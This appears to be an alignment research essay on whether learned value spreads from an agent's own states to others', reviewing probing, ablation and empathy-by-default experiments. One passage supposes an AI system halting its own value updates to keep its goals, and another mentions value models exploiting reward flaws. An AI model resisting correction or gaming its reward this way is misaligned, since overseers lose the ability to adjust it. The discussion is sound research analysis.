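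This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a model of someone else, but not that the agent builds that model with the machinery it uses for itself. In the main experiments the agent's own speed never changed, so the agent didn't need to represent it, and there was nothing to compare with its representation of the partner's speed. If the agent's speed also varied, researchers could train a probe to read it and test whether the same probe reads the partner's speed.

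Overlap in activity can also be low when two agents are very similar. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict records of simple simulated agents reacting to one another. Each agent has a hidden internal state, and the best possible predictor keeps a running estimate of it. The transformers kept their estimates for different agents in separate subspaces. When the researchers replaced the estimate for one agent with an estimate from another history, the forecasts moved about 98% of the way to what the new estimate implied.

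Keeping the estimates separate takes far fewer dimensions than a joint code for every combination of states. In one experiment, where several agents passed messages round a circle, estimating each agent's state took 8 dimensions. Separate estimates for $n$ agents therefore take $8n$ dimensions, while a joint code takes $9^n - 1$. For five agents, that is 40 against 59,048. With three or more agents, the networks' activity closely matched the pattern that separate estimates would produce.

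All the agents in that experiment came from the same family of simple processes, but they could be in different states at the same moment, so the predictor had to store their states separately. It could still have used the same weights to update every estimate. Likewise, a robot might apply one set of rules to its own injury and the cook's but store the results separately. A measurement of its activity would then show little overlap between the two cases, even though the robot used almost all the same machinery for both.

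Networks also need a good view of every agent's actions to keep their estimates separate. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions, the estimates became entangled, and the networks needed 27 dimensions on average instead of 16. The predictor in these experiments is always an outside observer, so they show how a network can represent other agents separately but not how it would represent itself among them.

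### Mice, chasers and robots

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, report an ablation that seems to come closer to testing reuse. They recorded simultaneously from two interacting mice, in a region at the front of the brain that is important for social behaviour, and looked for activity patterns that rose and fell together in both brains. These shared patterns accounted for about 30% of the variation in GABAergic neurons, but only about 5% in the more common glutamatergic neurons. When a divider separated the mice, the researchers found no significant shared patterns.

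They then trained pairs of artificial agents whose networks shared no weights. Both agents earned rewards for exploring, but one, the chaser, also earned them for keeping the other in view and colliding with it. These pairs developed shared patterns like those in the mice. The patterns hardly appeared when training rewarded only exploration, even if the agents could see each other.

In the ablation, Zhang and colleagues deleted the ten strongest shared patterns from the chaser's activity before it chose each move. The chaser then collided with the other agent less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. Deleting a similar amount of randomly chosen variation did not significantly reduce its social behaviour.

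The chaser clearly needed this activity, but "shared" here means correlated between two brains, not used by one brain for both itself and someone else. The chaser has to track where the other agent is going, and the other agent's network responds to its own movements, so their activity would correlate even if the chaser had a completely separate model of its target. In that case, deleting the correlated activity would still make the chaser lose track of the target. The result therefore doesn't show that disabling the machinery an agent uses for itself damages its prediction of others.

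Shared patterns don't indicate goodwill either. They were larger in pairs of mice that spent more time attacking each other, perhaps because fighting demands close attention. The artificial chaser's task was to get in the other agent's way. *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* extends the comparison to cooperation and again describes artificial agents whose representations resemble those of mice.

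Researchers would have to locate a network's self-machinery before they could ablate it. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) propose looking for the part of the network that changes least as a robot learns different things, since the robot itself is common to all its tasks. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and bob up and down, in repeated cycles. In a network with two layers of 150 units, a stable group of about 80 units formed in the first layer and about 30 in the second. Robots trained only to walk developed no comparable group.

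When the robot learned a new behaviour, freezing the stable group of units worked better than freezing an equally large group of more changeable units, and damaging the stable group did more harm. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call the stable group a minimal self but make no claim about consciousness. The group probably encodes how the robot's body moves, and may have little to do with the robot's goals.

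No other agent appears in these experiments. If a second robot were added, researchers could damage the stable group and see whether the first robot's predictions of the second worsened more than its predictions of a rolling ball. That would test whether the robot uses knowledge of its own body to predict another body, but not whether it uses its own goals to predict another's goals.

### Beliefs in language models

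Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes to test whether a language model represents what a character believes. In one of their test stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The model reads the story together with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The researchers then used the probes to read off whether the statement was true from Noor's point of view and from that of an all-knowing "oracle".

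They applied the probes to the attention heads of a model with 7 billion weights, which move information between words. Probes on many heads detected what was true for the oracle. For Noor, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Pushing the activity in the direction that combines "true for Noor" with "false for the oracle" raised the model's score on false-belief stories from 33% to 66% but lowered its score on true-belief stories from 95% to 85%. Pushes in random directions had almost no effect.

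The oracle's point of view is what the story presents as fact. Zhu and colleagues treat it as the model's own belief, which is why "self" is in their title, but even a model with no representation of itself would have to track the facts to answer questions about the milk. The experiment therefore shows that the model distinguishes Noor's belief from reality, but not that it distinguishes Noor from itself.

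Later work has the same limitation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of several model families in which representations of beliefs were more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Changes of wording that shouldn't matter shifted the representation of other people's beliefs but left the representation of the facts fairly stable. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended the method to models that also process images, and made a model more sensitive to differences in perspective by intervening on its attention heads.

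Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, worked out how a model keeps a belief apart from the facts. They gave models a text in which Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. They then searched for a small subspace that controls the answer, meaning that copying its contents from another example changes "blue" to a different colour. A subspace they found using questions about Anna's belief worked about 90% as well on questions about reality, so the models use much the same slot for both colours.

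A different part of the model's activity, at the end of the question, selects whether the model answers with the belief or the fact. When the researchers replaced the selector for reality with the one for belief, the model gave the colour Anna believed was correct, and the opposite replacement made it give the actual colour. This worked in every test. In one model, deleting the selector for belief reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

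This is close to the arrangement that description length favours, with one representation of the content and a small tag for whose view it is. The interventions of Steele and colleagues show that the part which controls the answer is largely common to beliefs and facts. Yet in one of the models, a probe on the activity at the colour word distinguished beliefs from facts perfectly. This illustrates the weakness of probes, since someone who had only that result might conclude that the model stores the two separately.

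This doesn't show that a model uses the same representation for its own beliefs and other people's. Testing that would require cases in which the model's own view differs from both Anna's belief and the facts, for example because someone has misinformed the model. It is also unclear which view would count as the model's own. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes to track how models represented which statements are true while they played historical figures. Instructions, examples and ordinary fine-tuning on a persona changed what the models said but left this representation largely intact. Deeper training in a character began to shift it, most clearly in the larger model. So a model may represent the beliefs of a character it plays briefly much as it represents Noor's. It may use a different representation for the beliefs of the assistant it has been extensively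 trained to be.

### Whether models predict themselves best

To predict other minds with its own machinery, a model must be able to run its decision process without acting on the result. Self-prediction experiments test this ability. One model, A, predicts how it would respond to a prompt. A second model, B, trains on a record of A's responses and then also predicts A's response to the prompt. If A is more accurate, it has some information about itself that B couldn't extract from the record.

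In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict properties of their own responses, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. The models predicted themselves better than other models could, and their predictions remained accurate after the researchers deliberately changed the models' behaviour. The method worked only on simple tasks.

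In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage. They asked 21 open models about grammar and about which words were likely to come next. A model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. A model's advantage in predicting itself therefore seems to depend on the task and the training, and these two results don't establish how general it is.

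The choice of questions also matters, because A can't show an advantage on prompts that every model answers alike. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) recommends scenarios that models resolve differently, such as one with a term that means different things in different fields or a request where following the instructions conflicts with being helpful.

A could succeed just by working out its answer and reporting a fact about it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and reaches that state by an internal route instead of through the model's earlier output. The report also has to come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. A model that works out its answer and reports it might fail this last requirement.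 That doesn't matter for reuse, because someone who imagines being in the cook's position also just makes a decision and reads off the result.

Privileged self-prediction is therefore evidence for part of what reuse requires. The network would also have to substitute somebody else's beliefs and goals for its own. It might instead predict itself by running its own decision process and predict people with a separate model learned from text. The advantage is also compatible with a general model of agents. If the network makes its own decisions with that model, it can run the model on itself and predict its own behavior better than any observer could.

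A model's errors about others would be more informative. Suppose model A chooses the long-term option 80% of the time, model B chooses it 40% of the time, and A forecasts 60% for B. A may be treating B as partly like itself, or it may have learned that 60% is typical of language models. Researchers could train A to choose the long-term option only 20% of the time, without giving it any new information about B. If its forecast for B also fell, A would probably be using its own decision process to predict B. They would also need to ask A to forecast something with no preferences, such as a coin labelled "short-term" on one side and "long-term" on the other, to check whether the training had only made A more likely to answer "short-term".

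## How value could spread to others, and whether learning removes it

A network can use the same representation for its own injuries and everyone else's and still care only about its own. The representation describes the situation, and a separate part of the system, the learned value model, estimates how good or bad it is. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* proposes a way for these estimates to spread from a system's own states to other people's. Millidge and Byrnes disagree mainly about what happens as the system keeps learning.

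### From similar codes to similar values

A robot's reward may be a single number, while its world model describes each situation with thousands. Its value model has to generalise from the situations the robot has experienced to all others, including ones the robot only simulates while planning.

Millidge argues that a world model that compresses well gives "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" similar codes, because most of what it has learned about injuries doesn't depend on who has them. A value model that generalises smoothly gives similar values to similar codes, so one trained only on the robot's own injuries will give the cook's injuries a negative value too. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy" and regards it as an error in the value model, since the reward itself can be entirely selfish.

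He adds that a robot could rule out the mistake completely only by keeping duplicate concepts, which he considers wasteful. That is true of the representation, but a robot with a single concept of injury can still avoid the mistake if its value model uses the agent tag.

A commenter under the essay pointed out that a forecast of reward doesn't have to influence what an agent does, any more than a forecast that some number will be odd. Spillover changes behaviour only if it reaches the estimate the agent uses to make decisions. In reinforcement learning, this estimate is called the value function, and it is the total future reward expected from a given situation.

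Millidge predicts from this mechanism that empathy should vary by degrees and be stronger towards beings that resemble the observer, since their states will have more similar codes. It should appear in any agent that learns to estimate value from a general world model, which in his view includes mammals, birds and perhaps future AI systems. It should also depend on how well both models generalise. He expects larger models to extend empathy more widely, but notes that they may also make finer distinctions, which could narrow it instead.

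A preference for similar beings is weak evidence for the theory, because a mechanism that evolved to favour relatives and allies would also produce it. Millidge has a more useful suggestion for AI systems, which is to present them with test situations during training and measure how their value models respond to other people's states. Researchers would have to repeat the test throughout training to find out whether any spillover lasts.

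### A value model with two weights

A very small value model shows how the spillover arises. Suppose the robot's world model passes it two numbers. The first, $s$, is 1 when somebody is in pain and 0 otherwise. The second, $a$, is the agent tag, which is 1 for the robot and 0 for the cook. The value model computes

$$V = w s + m s a$$

The weight $w$ is the value of pain no matter who has it, and $m$ is the extra value of the robot's own pain. Both start at zero.

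The robot has often been in pain, with a reward of −1 each time, but has never seen the cook in pain. After each experience, gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. For the robot's own pain, both inputs are 1, so the two weights always move by the same amount. They stop at $w = m = -0.5$, where they add up to −1, the correct value for the robot's own pain. For the cook, $a$ is 0, so only $w$ contributes, and the robot values her pain at −0.5 although her pain has never lowered the robot's reward.

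The robot's experience is equally consistent with all pain being bad and with only its own pain being bad. Any two weights that add up to −1 would match the data, and gradient descent happens to divide the value equally between them.

The same reasoning works for longer codes. If $x_{\text{self}}$ is the code for the robot's own pain and $x_{\text{other}}$ is the code for the cook's, then a value model that adds up weighted inputs, starts from zero and trains only on the robot's own pain will arrive at

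$$V_{\text{other}} = V_{\text{self}} \times \frac{x_{\text{self}} \cdot x_{\text{other}}}{x_{\text{self}} \cdot x_{\text{self}}}$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the example, the codes are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which gives a half. If nine numbers described the pain and only one was a tag, the robot would value the cook's pain at −0.9. This is Millidge's claim about similarity and degrees in its simplest form.

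The result also depends on how the world model encodes who is who. If the tag is −1 for the cook instead of 0, the codes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the products cancel, and no value spreads. So a shared representation doesn't guarantee even the initial spillover. In a deep network, the relationship between similarity and value is less simple than this formula, so measuring overlap wouldn't directly give the amount of spillover.

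### Tofu and feta

Byrnes objects that the robot will soon have experience of other people too. He first made this objection in the comments under Millidge's essay, using chocolate as an example. A learner that enjoys chocolate may at first expect a reward when somebody else eats it. When the learner gets no chocolate, the value model registers an error, and learning reduces the expectation.

In the example, the cook burns her hand and the robot loses nothing. The value model estimated −0.5 and the correct answer was 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each such observation removes a tenth of $w$, so after 20 of them the robot values the cook's pain at

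$$-0.5 \times 0.9^{20} \approx -0.06$$

This correction also weakens the robot's estimate of its own pain to −0.56, because that estimate depends on $w$ too. The next few times the robot is in pain, it relearns the full negative value, but it again divides the correction equally between the two weights, which brings back part of the spillover.

| | $w$ | $m$ | Robot's own pain | Cook's pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
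| After the robot's own pain alone | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| After seeing the cook in pain 20 times | −0.06 | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.06 |
| After relearning its own pain | −0.28 | −0.72 | −1.00 | −0.28 |
| After many such rounds | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

Each round leaves about 56% of the spillover. If the two kinds of experience alternate, it takes about 45 of each to bring the value of the cook's pain to −0.06, while the robot's estimate of its own pain stays between −0.85 and −1. The spillover lasts a little longer than in the first calculation, but it still disappears. By the end, all the value is in $m$, which counts only when the tag marks the pain as the robot's own.

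*Against empathy-by-default* makes the same argument with tofu and feta. The two foods look alike, and people eat both with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta. Eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are at least as different, since only eating it fills the stomach. A world model has to distinguish the two situations to make good predictions about either, and the value model can then learn to value them differently.

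Byrnes accepts that value spreads at first. A child who loves tofu may feel good about feta on first sight, and a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He thinks this hardly matters, because the motivational effect "doesn't even last five minutes". The overlap in meaning does last, since some of the same neurons represent tofu whoever is eating it. Researchers have measured this kind of overlap in trained networks.

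He also thinks the correction can come before any direct experience. The child may lose interest in the feta as soon as somebody explains that it isn't tofu. In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes distinguishes two reasons for wanting to pick up tofu with a fork. Someone who enjoys the feeling of the fork sliding in can reasonably expect to enjoy it with feta too, but someone who just likes the taste of tofu has no such reason to want the feta and won't be drawn to it. A good value model keeps track of why something is valuable and whether that reason applies to the new case. For example, a person without sympathy dislikes being punched because it hurts, and that reason doesn't apply when the punch lands on Ahmed.

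The two-weight model can't reason like this, so it probably makes the correction look slower than it would be in a capable system. But it also has a strong, clear tag, which speeds the correction up. If the tag is only a tenth as strong, so that $a$ is 0.1 for the robot and 0 for the cook, the robot initially values the cook's pain at −0.99 and needs about 4,100 alternating pairs of experiences to bring this to −0.06. The robot also comes to underestimate its own pain, which could lead it to take dangerous risks. Its estimate falls to about half the true value within the first few dozen pairs and is still only about 70% of it after 1,000.

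A weak tag might therefore preserve spillover for a long time, but it would seriously impair the system. A weak tag is also unlikely in a system that predicts people well, because confusing itself with the cook would ruin its forecasts. This kind of long-lasting spillover is most likely in immature systems that haven't yet learned to tell themselves from others.

### What Millidge conceded

Millidge agreed with much of the objection, saying that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and become desensitised to things they have seen many times. He proposed that some empathy survives because the brain passes the error signal to another region. This region checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, then sends back a real reward or punishment. Millidge thinks that both shared happiness and schadenfreude could develop this way.

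Byrnes asked how that region would recognise a friend, and exactly what it would do with the signal. He had suggested a related mechanism, in which the brain detects that a thought is about someone else's feelings and withholds the error signal. Both were now describing extra machinery that would protect or replace spillover, and were no longer disagreeing about whether ordinary learning preserves it.

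Millidge's essay describes a process that could remove spillover without any such machinery. He holds that people learn to suppress their empathy for rivals and outsiders, and infers that the brain has a learned component that adjusts its value estimates to the context. Evolution can't have specified who the outsiders would be, so people have to learn whom to exclude. If a system can learn to discount some people's pain, it could learn to discount everyone's, unless something discourages it.

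When other commenters argued that strong optimisation would remove the effect, Millidge agreed that it probably would. He suggests that if spillover gives a system some concern for others early in training, engineers could reward and extend that concern before it fades. He also expects almost any such signal to break down under enough optimisation pressure, so engineers would have to limit the pressure without making the system much less capable. This is a reasonable research proposal, but under it lasting empathy would come from deliberate training.

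The wrong value might also spread. One commenter pointed out that if Millidge likes chocolate and an observer picks up his values, the observer will probably conclude that it is good to eat chocolate, but not necessarily that it is good for Millidge to eat chocolate. The two would then come into conflict if there were only one bar.

### When correction doesn't come

Learning can remove spillover only if the system has the relevant experiences, and negative spillover makes those experiences less common. A robot that values the cook's pain at −0.5 will avoid situations in which she gets hurt, so it will have fewer chances to learn that they do it no harm. With positive spillover, a robot that expects to benefit from the cook's dinner will go and watch her eat it, and will soon learn that it doesn't benefit.

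Human phobias can persist in a similar way. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes explains how a fear can sustain itself. If the thought of spiders triggers a strong bodily reaction, the brain may treat that reaction as confirmation, and the fear can survive thousands of harmless encounters. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he mentions childhood phobias and regional accents as exceptions to his general view that people keep learning from rewards throughout life.

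However, a robot can avoid the cook's pain either by preventing it or by looking away. Looking away is often easier, and it preserves the spillover without helping the cook. A commenter on Millidge's essay described liking hamburgers and not thinking about how they are made, since seeing it would probably put the commenter off. A robot that works beside the cook will see some of her injuries even if it tries to look away, and in the two-weight model a few dozen are enough to remove the spillover.

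Spillover could also survive because the system stops learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, note that most real-world reinforcement-learning systems stop learning at deployment and resume only when they perform badly enough to need retraining. If the robot trained alone and its weights then stayed fixed, it would keep valuing the cook's pain at −0.5. If it had instead seen her in pain 45 times during training, alternating with its own pain, the value would stay at only −0.06.

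This is a real possibility for current AI systems, but only if the system learns what is good for itself before it learns much about anyone else's rewards or losses, and training ends soon afterwards. That sequence is unusual. Language models learn about people first, Behdin and colleagues argue that the best deployed agents never stop adapting, and Byrnes expects the brain-like AI he studies to learn continuously.

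An AI system might also stop the updates itself. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* compares this to someone who avoids cigarettes because they don't want to become addicted. An agent with goals for the distant future usually has a reason to keep them, since a later version with different goals would pursue those instead. If a system still cared about the cook when it became able to protect its values, it might therefore choose to go on caring. But it would need considerable experience of the world to understand its own learning, and the spillover would probably be gone by then.

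Stopping the value model's updates causes another problem. The world model it reads from keeps changing, so what the value model learned earlier gradually loses its meaning. A weight that once meant "pain is bad" may come to apply to something else. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) presents this as one side of a dilemma, the other being that a value model that keeps learning eventually learns to exploit flaws in the reward.

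Byrnes used to associate a pause in value learning with the kindness people show to those who can't reward or punish them. In the 2026 essay he says he overstated the connection. He now thinks that such a pause by itself produces phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness requires a reward that responds to how other people are doing.

### When another's pain really costs something

The cook's pain may also be bad for the robot. Suppose that when the cook is hurt, she drops the robot's tray three times in ten, and each drop gives the robot a reward of −1. The value model learns the average, so its estimate of the cook's pain settles near −0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate typically varies by about 0.1 around this figure. More experience makes the estimate more reliable instead of removing it.

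The robot would reach −0.3 from any starting point, so this value is an ordinary forecast that the cook's injuries tend to lead to losses, not spillover. The forecast lasts only as long as her injuries keep leading to losses. If somebody fixes the tray to the robot's arm, 20 injuries without a loss bring the estimate to about −0.04. A better world model could also reduce the robot's concern without any change in the kitchen. If the losses occur only when the cook is holding the tray, the robot will learn to value her pain at −1 in those cases and at 0 otherwise.

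A robot that plans could ignore the cook and protect the tray. In the comments under *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes makes a similar distinction between people who are kind because it benefits them and people who find another person's happiness rewarding in itself. The first kind may turn on someone as soon as circumstances change.

One commenter there argued that the connection is stronger than it looks in very social species. The young depend on others for food and safety, and being nice to people is beneficial in almost every environment, so perhaps no special machinery is needed. Byrnes replied that people readily drop habits that stop benefiting them. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him as a child, but he started without a second thought once he was old enough. Adolescents often care little about their parents' well-being even while they still depend on it.

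Matthew Barnett, whom Byrnes had mentioned, gave a different account in the discussion. He thinks most people learn that hurting others doesn't benefit them and then adopt this lesson as a moral principle, which is why they don't betray each other the moment it becomes profitable. Byrnes answered that wearing comfortable shoes and using a bookmark are also usually good ideas, but people don't turn these habits into moral rules. He attributes the difference to an innate drive to follow norms that admired people approve of. Barnett accepted that only some useful habits become principles, and suggested that these are the ones that help people trust each other.

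An AI system might learn a rule against harming people from the same kind of incentives. But if Byrnes is right, it could abandon the rule when the incentives changed, unless it also had something like the human drive to take pride in following norms.

### When the value model is too simple

The two-weight model can separate the robot's pain from the cook's because $m$ applies to the combination of pain and self. A simpler value model might only add up separate contributions, with one weight for whether there is pain, another for whether the situation concerns the robot, and a constant. If four situations are equally common, the estimates with the smallest average squared error are these:

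| Situation | Actual reward | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in pain | −1 | −0.75 |
| Robot not in pain | 0 | −0.25 |
| Cook in pain | 0 | −0.25 |
| Cook not in pain | 0 | 0.25 |

However much data it gets, this robot will value the cook being in pain 0.5 lower than her being well. This is the clearest case of spillover lasting without any special mechanism. But the robot also underestimates how bad its own pain is, and regards its own situation as slightly unpleasant even when nothing is wrong.

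The limitation disappears if the world model provides a single number for "my own pain". The value model can then give that number a weight of −1 and everything else a weight of zero, which makes all four estimates correct. Large networks easily form combined features like this one, and the robot needs it for prediction anyway, because its own pain and the cook's have different consequences. A simple value model therefore preserves spillover only when the world model is simple too.

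Byrnes uses a similar idea to explain why people still wince when they see someone punched in the stomach. He thinks the brain has a relatively simple predictor for when to tense the stomach, and uses roughly 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad. The simple predictor might confuse situations that the larger system can tell apart.

A reflex may also learn slowly from false alarms. In a comment under *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes points out that if a flash in the corner of the eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it makes sense to flinch every time. Fifty unnecessary flinches do less harm than one serious injury. If the learning rate in the two-weight example were 0.002 for false alarms instead of 0.1, the first drop from −0.5 to −0.06 would take about 1,050 observations instead of 20. Spillover could therefore last for years in a reflex. But a wince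 takes almost no effort, while helping someone can take a lot, so a system has much more reason to correct the values that guide its plans than to correct its reflexes.

### Sympathy Reward

In all of these conditions, the reward depends only on how the robot itself is doing. If the reward also depends on how others are doing, learning has no error to correct. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −0.4 whenever it believes the cook is in pain. In the two-weight model, $w$ then settles at −0.4 and $m$ at −0.6, and further experience keeps them there.

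Byrnes thinks people have an innate reward of this kind, which he calls Sympathy Reward in *Social drives 1*. It makes a friend's pleasure pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant, even when the friend is far away and the person is only thinking about them.

He uses spiders to explain how a thought can produce a real reward. Genes can build a detector that triggers an innate punishment when a large spider is in plain view, but they can't build one for a spider that somebody has good reason to think is behind the sofa. If only the value model generalised from the visible spider to the hidden one, the fear would fade, because the detector triggers no punishment when the person's eyes are closed. For the fear to last, the generalisation has to happen earlier, in a learned predictor that detects the hidden spider's resemblance to the visible one and triggers the innate punishment. The value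 model then learns from that punishment as it would from any other.

Compassion presents a harder version of this problem. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into a part that learns almost from nothing and a part whose logic the genes specify. The second part issues the rewards, but it has no built-in way to tell which learned pattern means that a friend is sad. Byrnes's proposed solution works roughly like this:

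1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and human touch, and set off a signal that another person is present.
2. A learned predictor trains on this signal and comes to trigger it from thoughts as well. It updates only when somebody is actually there, so it doesn't unlearn its response to people who are absent.
3. The signal briefly turns attention away from the person's own bodily sensations. If the learning part of the brain represents a feeling at that moment, the innate part treats it as the other person's feeling.
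4. The innate part then issues a reward or a punishment, depending on the feeling and on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy.

The third step, which the 2024 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* calls a "transient empathetic simulation", uses shared representations. The innate part can interpret a thought about a friend's sadness because the thought uses some of the same machinery as the person's own sadness. Byrnes thinks evolution made use of this overlap, which Millidge also relies on, by adding a detector, a rule about when to learn, and a reward.

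Sympathy Reward also explains concern for people who could never return a favour. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being offers Byrnes a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that will destroy a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would find out, and the aliens are too far away to affect him. He would refuse, because knowing what he had done would be painful. A reward that depends only on visible events can't produce this reaction.

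The mechanism can also fail in the same ways as simple spillover. People can escape the unpleasantness of someone else's suffering by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, or persuading themselves that the person is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, because others admire compassion.

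According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, engineers would need to take at least three steps to build Sympathy Reward into an AI system. They would have to find or create concepts of human emotion inside the system and label them so that the reward code could refer to them. They would also have to make sure the system uses these concepts when it notices or thinks about people, and connect the concepts to the reward. Byrnes has ideas about each step but no complete plan.

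He also doesn't think Sympathy Reward would be safe by itself. A powerful system that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. He thinks a second innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward, prevents this in people. It makes people want their friends to think well of them, and leads them to take pride in respecting other people's wishes. How strong each drive would have to be in an AI system is an open question.

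### Valuing what others want

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (Kaj Sotala, 2023) proposes that people have an innate motivation to see those they care about get what they want. In his account, a person simulates what someone else would prefer, and an extra component makes that outcome rewarding. For example, Sotala has no interest in ball-jointed dolls, but when a friend who collects them gets a new one, he imagines her enjoying it and feels happy.

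Spillover alone would handle this case badly, because it gives another person's state the value that a similar state has for the observer. A robot that likes being plugged in might also like plugging in the cook. Under Sotala's hypothesis, the robot would first work out that the cook doesn't want this, using either its own machinery, a general model of agents, or a separate model of the cook. Sotala notes that language models simulate people reasonably well despite having a very different architecture from humans, so the hypothesis doesn't depend on systems modelling others as versions of themselves.

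The spread of value to others does depend on the extra component. In the formula that mixes $G_{\text{self}}$ and $G_{\text{other}}$, a simulation of the cook supplies $G_{\text{other}}$, but the component has to raise λ above zero. Sotala's own example shows that simulation isn't enough for value to spread. When a despot and a servant carry a table across a room, each has to anticipate what the other wants, even if they hate each other.

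Sotala nevertheless thinks the component may be small. Any AI system that follows instructions well has to predict what people want, so it would already have most of the necessary machinery. He therefore expects advances in capabilities to provide much of what kindness requires.

In the comments under the essay, Byrnes replied that the same argument would work for almost any goal. An advanced AI will also have a clear concept of not killing everyone, so by that argument engineers would only need to add a component that makes it value that concept. He asked what the component is, how it works, and whether it would still work in unfamiliar situations and under strong optimisation.

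Sotala answered that other people's preferences may be a more natural target than a specific rule. He argued that language had turned out to be surprisingly easy for large networks to learn, and that a small change in the reward function might similarly lead a system from pursuing its own well-being to pursuing other people's, though he said he didn't know what the change would be. Byrnes replied that even if researchers found a representation of people's preferences inside a trained model, they still wouldn't know what reward function to write.

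Where the component is located also determines whether it would last. If it is part of the reward, as in Byrnes's account of sympathy, further learning will maintain it. If it exists only in the learned value model, and the cook's satisfaction brings the robot no reward, learning will remove it just as it removes spillover.

A reward for fulfilling preferences also has to specify whose preferences count. Sotala worries that it may be fairly easy to make an AI system care only about what one person or a small group wants. Such a system could impose those people's values on everyone else, however cruel or indifferent those values were.

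## Tests of whether value travels in artificial systems

To test for value spillover, researchers need a system whose reward depends only on its own condition. They then let it represent somebody else's condition, give it a way to affect that condition, and see whether its choices change. The kitchen robot would have to gain and lose nothing from the cook's injuries. Otherwise, it might protect her only to save its tray.

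A good control would be a second robot for which heat is harmless. Suppose both robots can move the cook's hand off the stove by making a small sacrifice. If value has spread from a robot's own burns to the cook's, the robot that can be burned should help her more often than the one that can't. If they help equally often, something else is causing the help. None of the experiments below includes this comparison, but several are close enough to be informative.

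Researchers would have to repeat the test throughout training and make sure that helping requires little sacrifice. A robot that cares a little about the cook might move her hand away from the fire but not put its own hand in the fire for her, so a test that requires a large sacrifice would miss weak concern.

### A hungry partner

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, comes closest to this test. Their simplest task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to a partner that can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low unless it is fed, and only food restores its energy. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

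The possessor's reward depends on its drive $D$, a number that measures how far its body is from the desired state. The drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low, and the reward is proportional to any reduction. In some conditions, Yoshida and Man coupled the agents by adding half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\, D_{\text{partner}}$$

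Without coupling, the possessor rarely passed food, even when it could see the partner's energy. Its reward came from reducing its own drive, not from staying alive, so a well-fed possessor lost nothing when its partner starved and the run ended. With coupling, it kept both agents fed. A coupled possessor that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food very often as a precaution, while one that could see it did so mainly when that energy was low.

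Sharing carried little risk for the possessor in this task. A well-fed possessor that passes food has a 10% risk of spending a step at low energy before it can eat, while a hungry partner that gets the food stays well fed for about ten steps on average. Roughly, then, a possessor that gave the partner's drive a weight of only 0.01 would do about as well by sharing as by always eating. The lack of sharing therefore suggests that any spillover was very weak, although an advantage that small could easily get lost in the noise of training.

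In another task, the food is at one end of a five-square corridor and the partner is stuck at the other. The possessor has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. This time the possessor can't observe the partner's energy directly. It sees only an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computes from the partner's energy. The possessor has an identical network for its own expressions, so it can learn to read the partner by practising on itself:

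1. It observes its own expression and its own energy.
2. It trains a decoder to work out the energy from the expression.
3. It applies the decoder to the partner's expression.

This is a simple form of reuse, because the possessor understands its partner through something it learned entirely from its own body. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived.

| What the possessor had | Without coupling | With coupling |
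|---|---|---|
| The partner's expression as an input | 356 | 2,625 |
| The partner's decoded energy as an input | 342 | 2,812 |
| Neither as an input | not reported | 2,147 |

Energy falls by 0.003 per step in this task, and the run ends if either agent's energy reaches −1. A partner that starts at the ideal level of 0 and never eats would last about 333 steps. The uncoupled runs lasted about that long, so the possessors in them apparently gave almost no help, even when they could decode how hungry the partner was.

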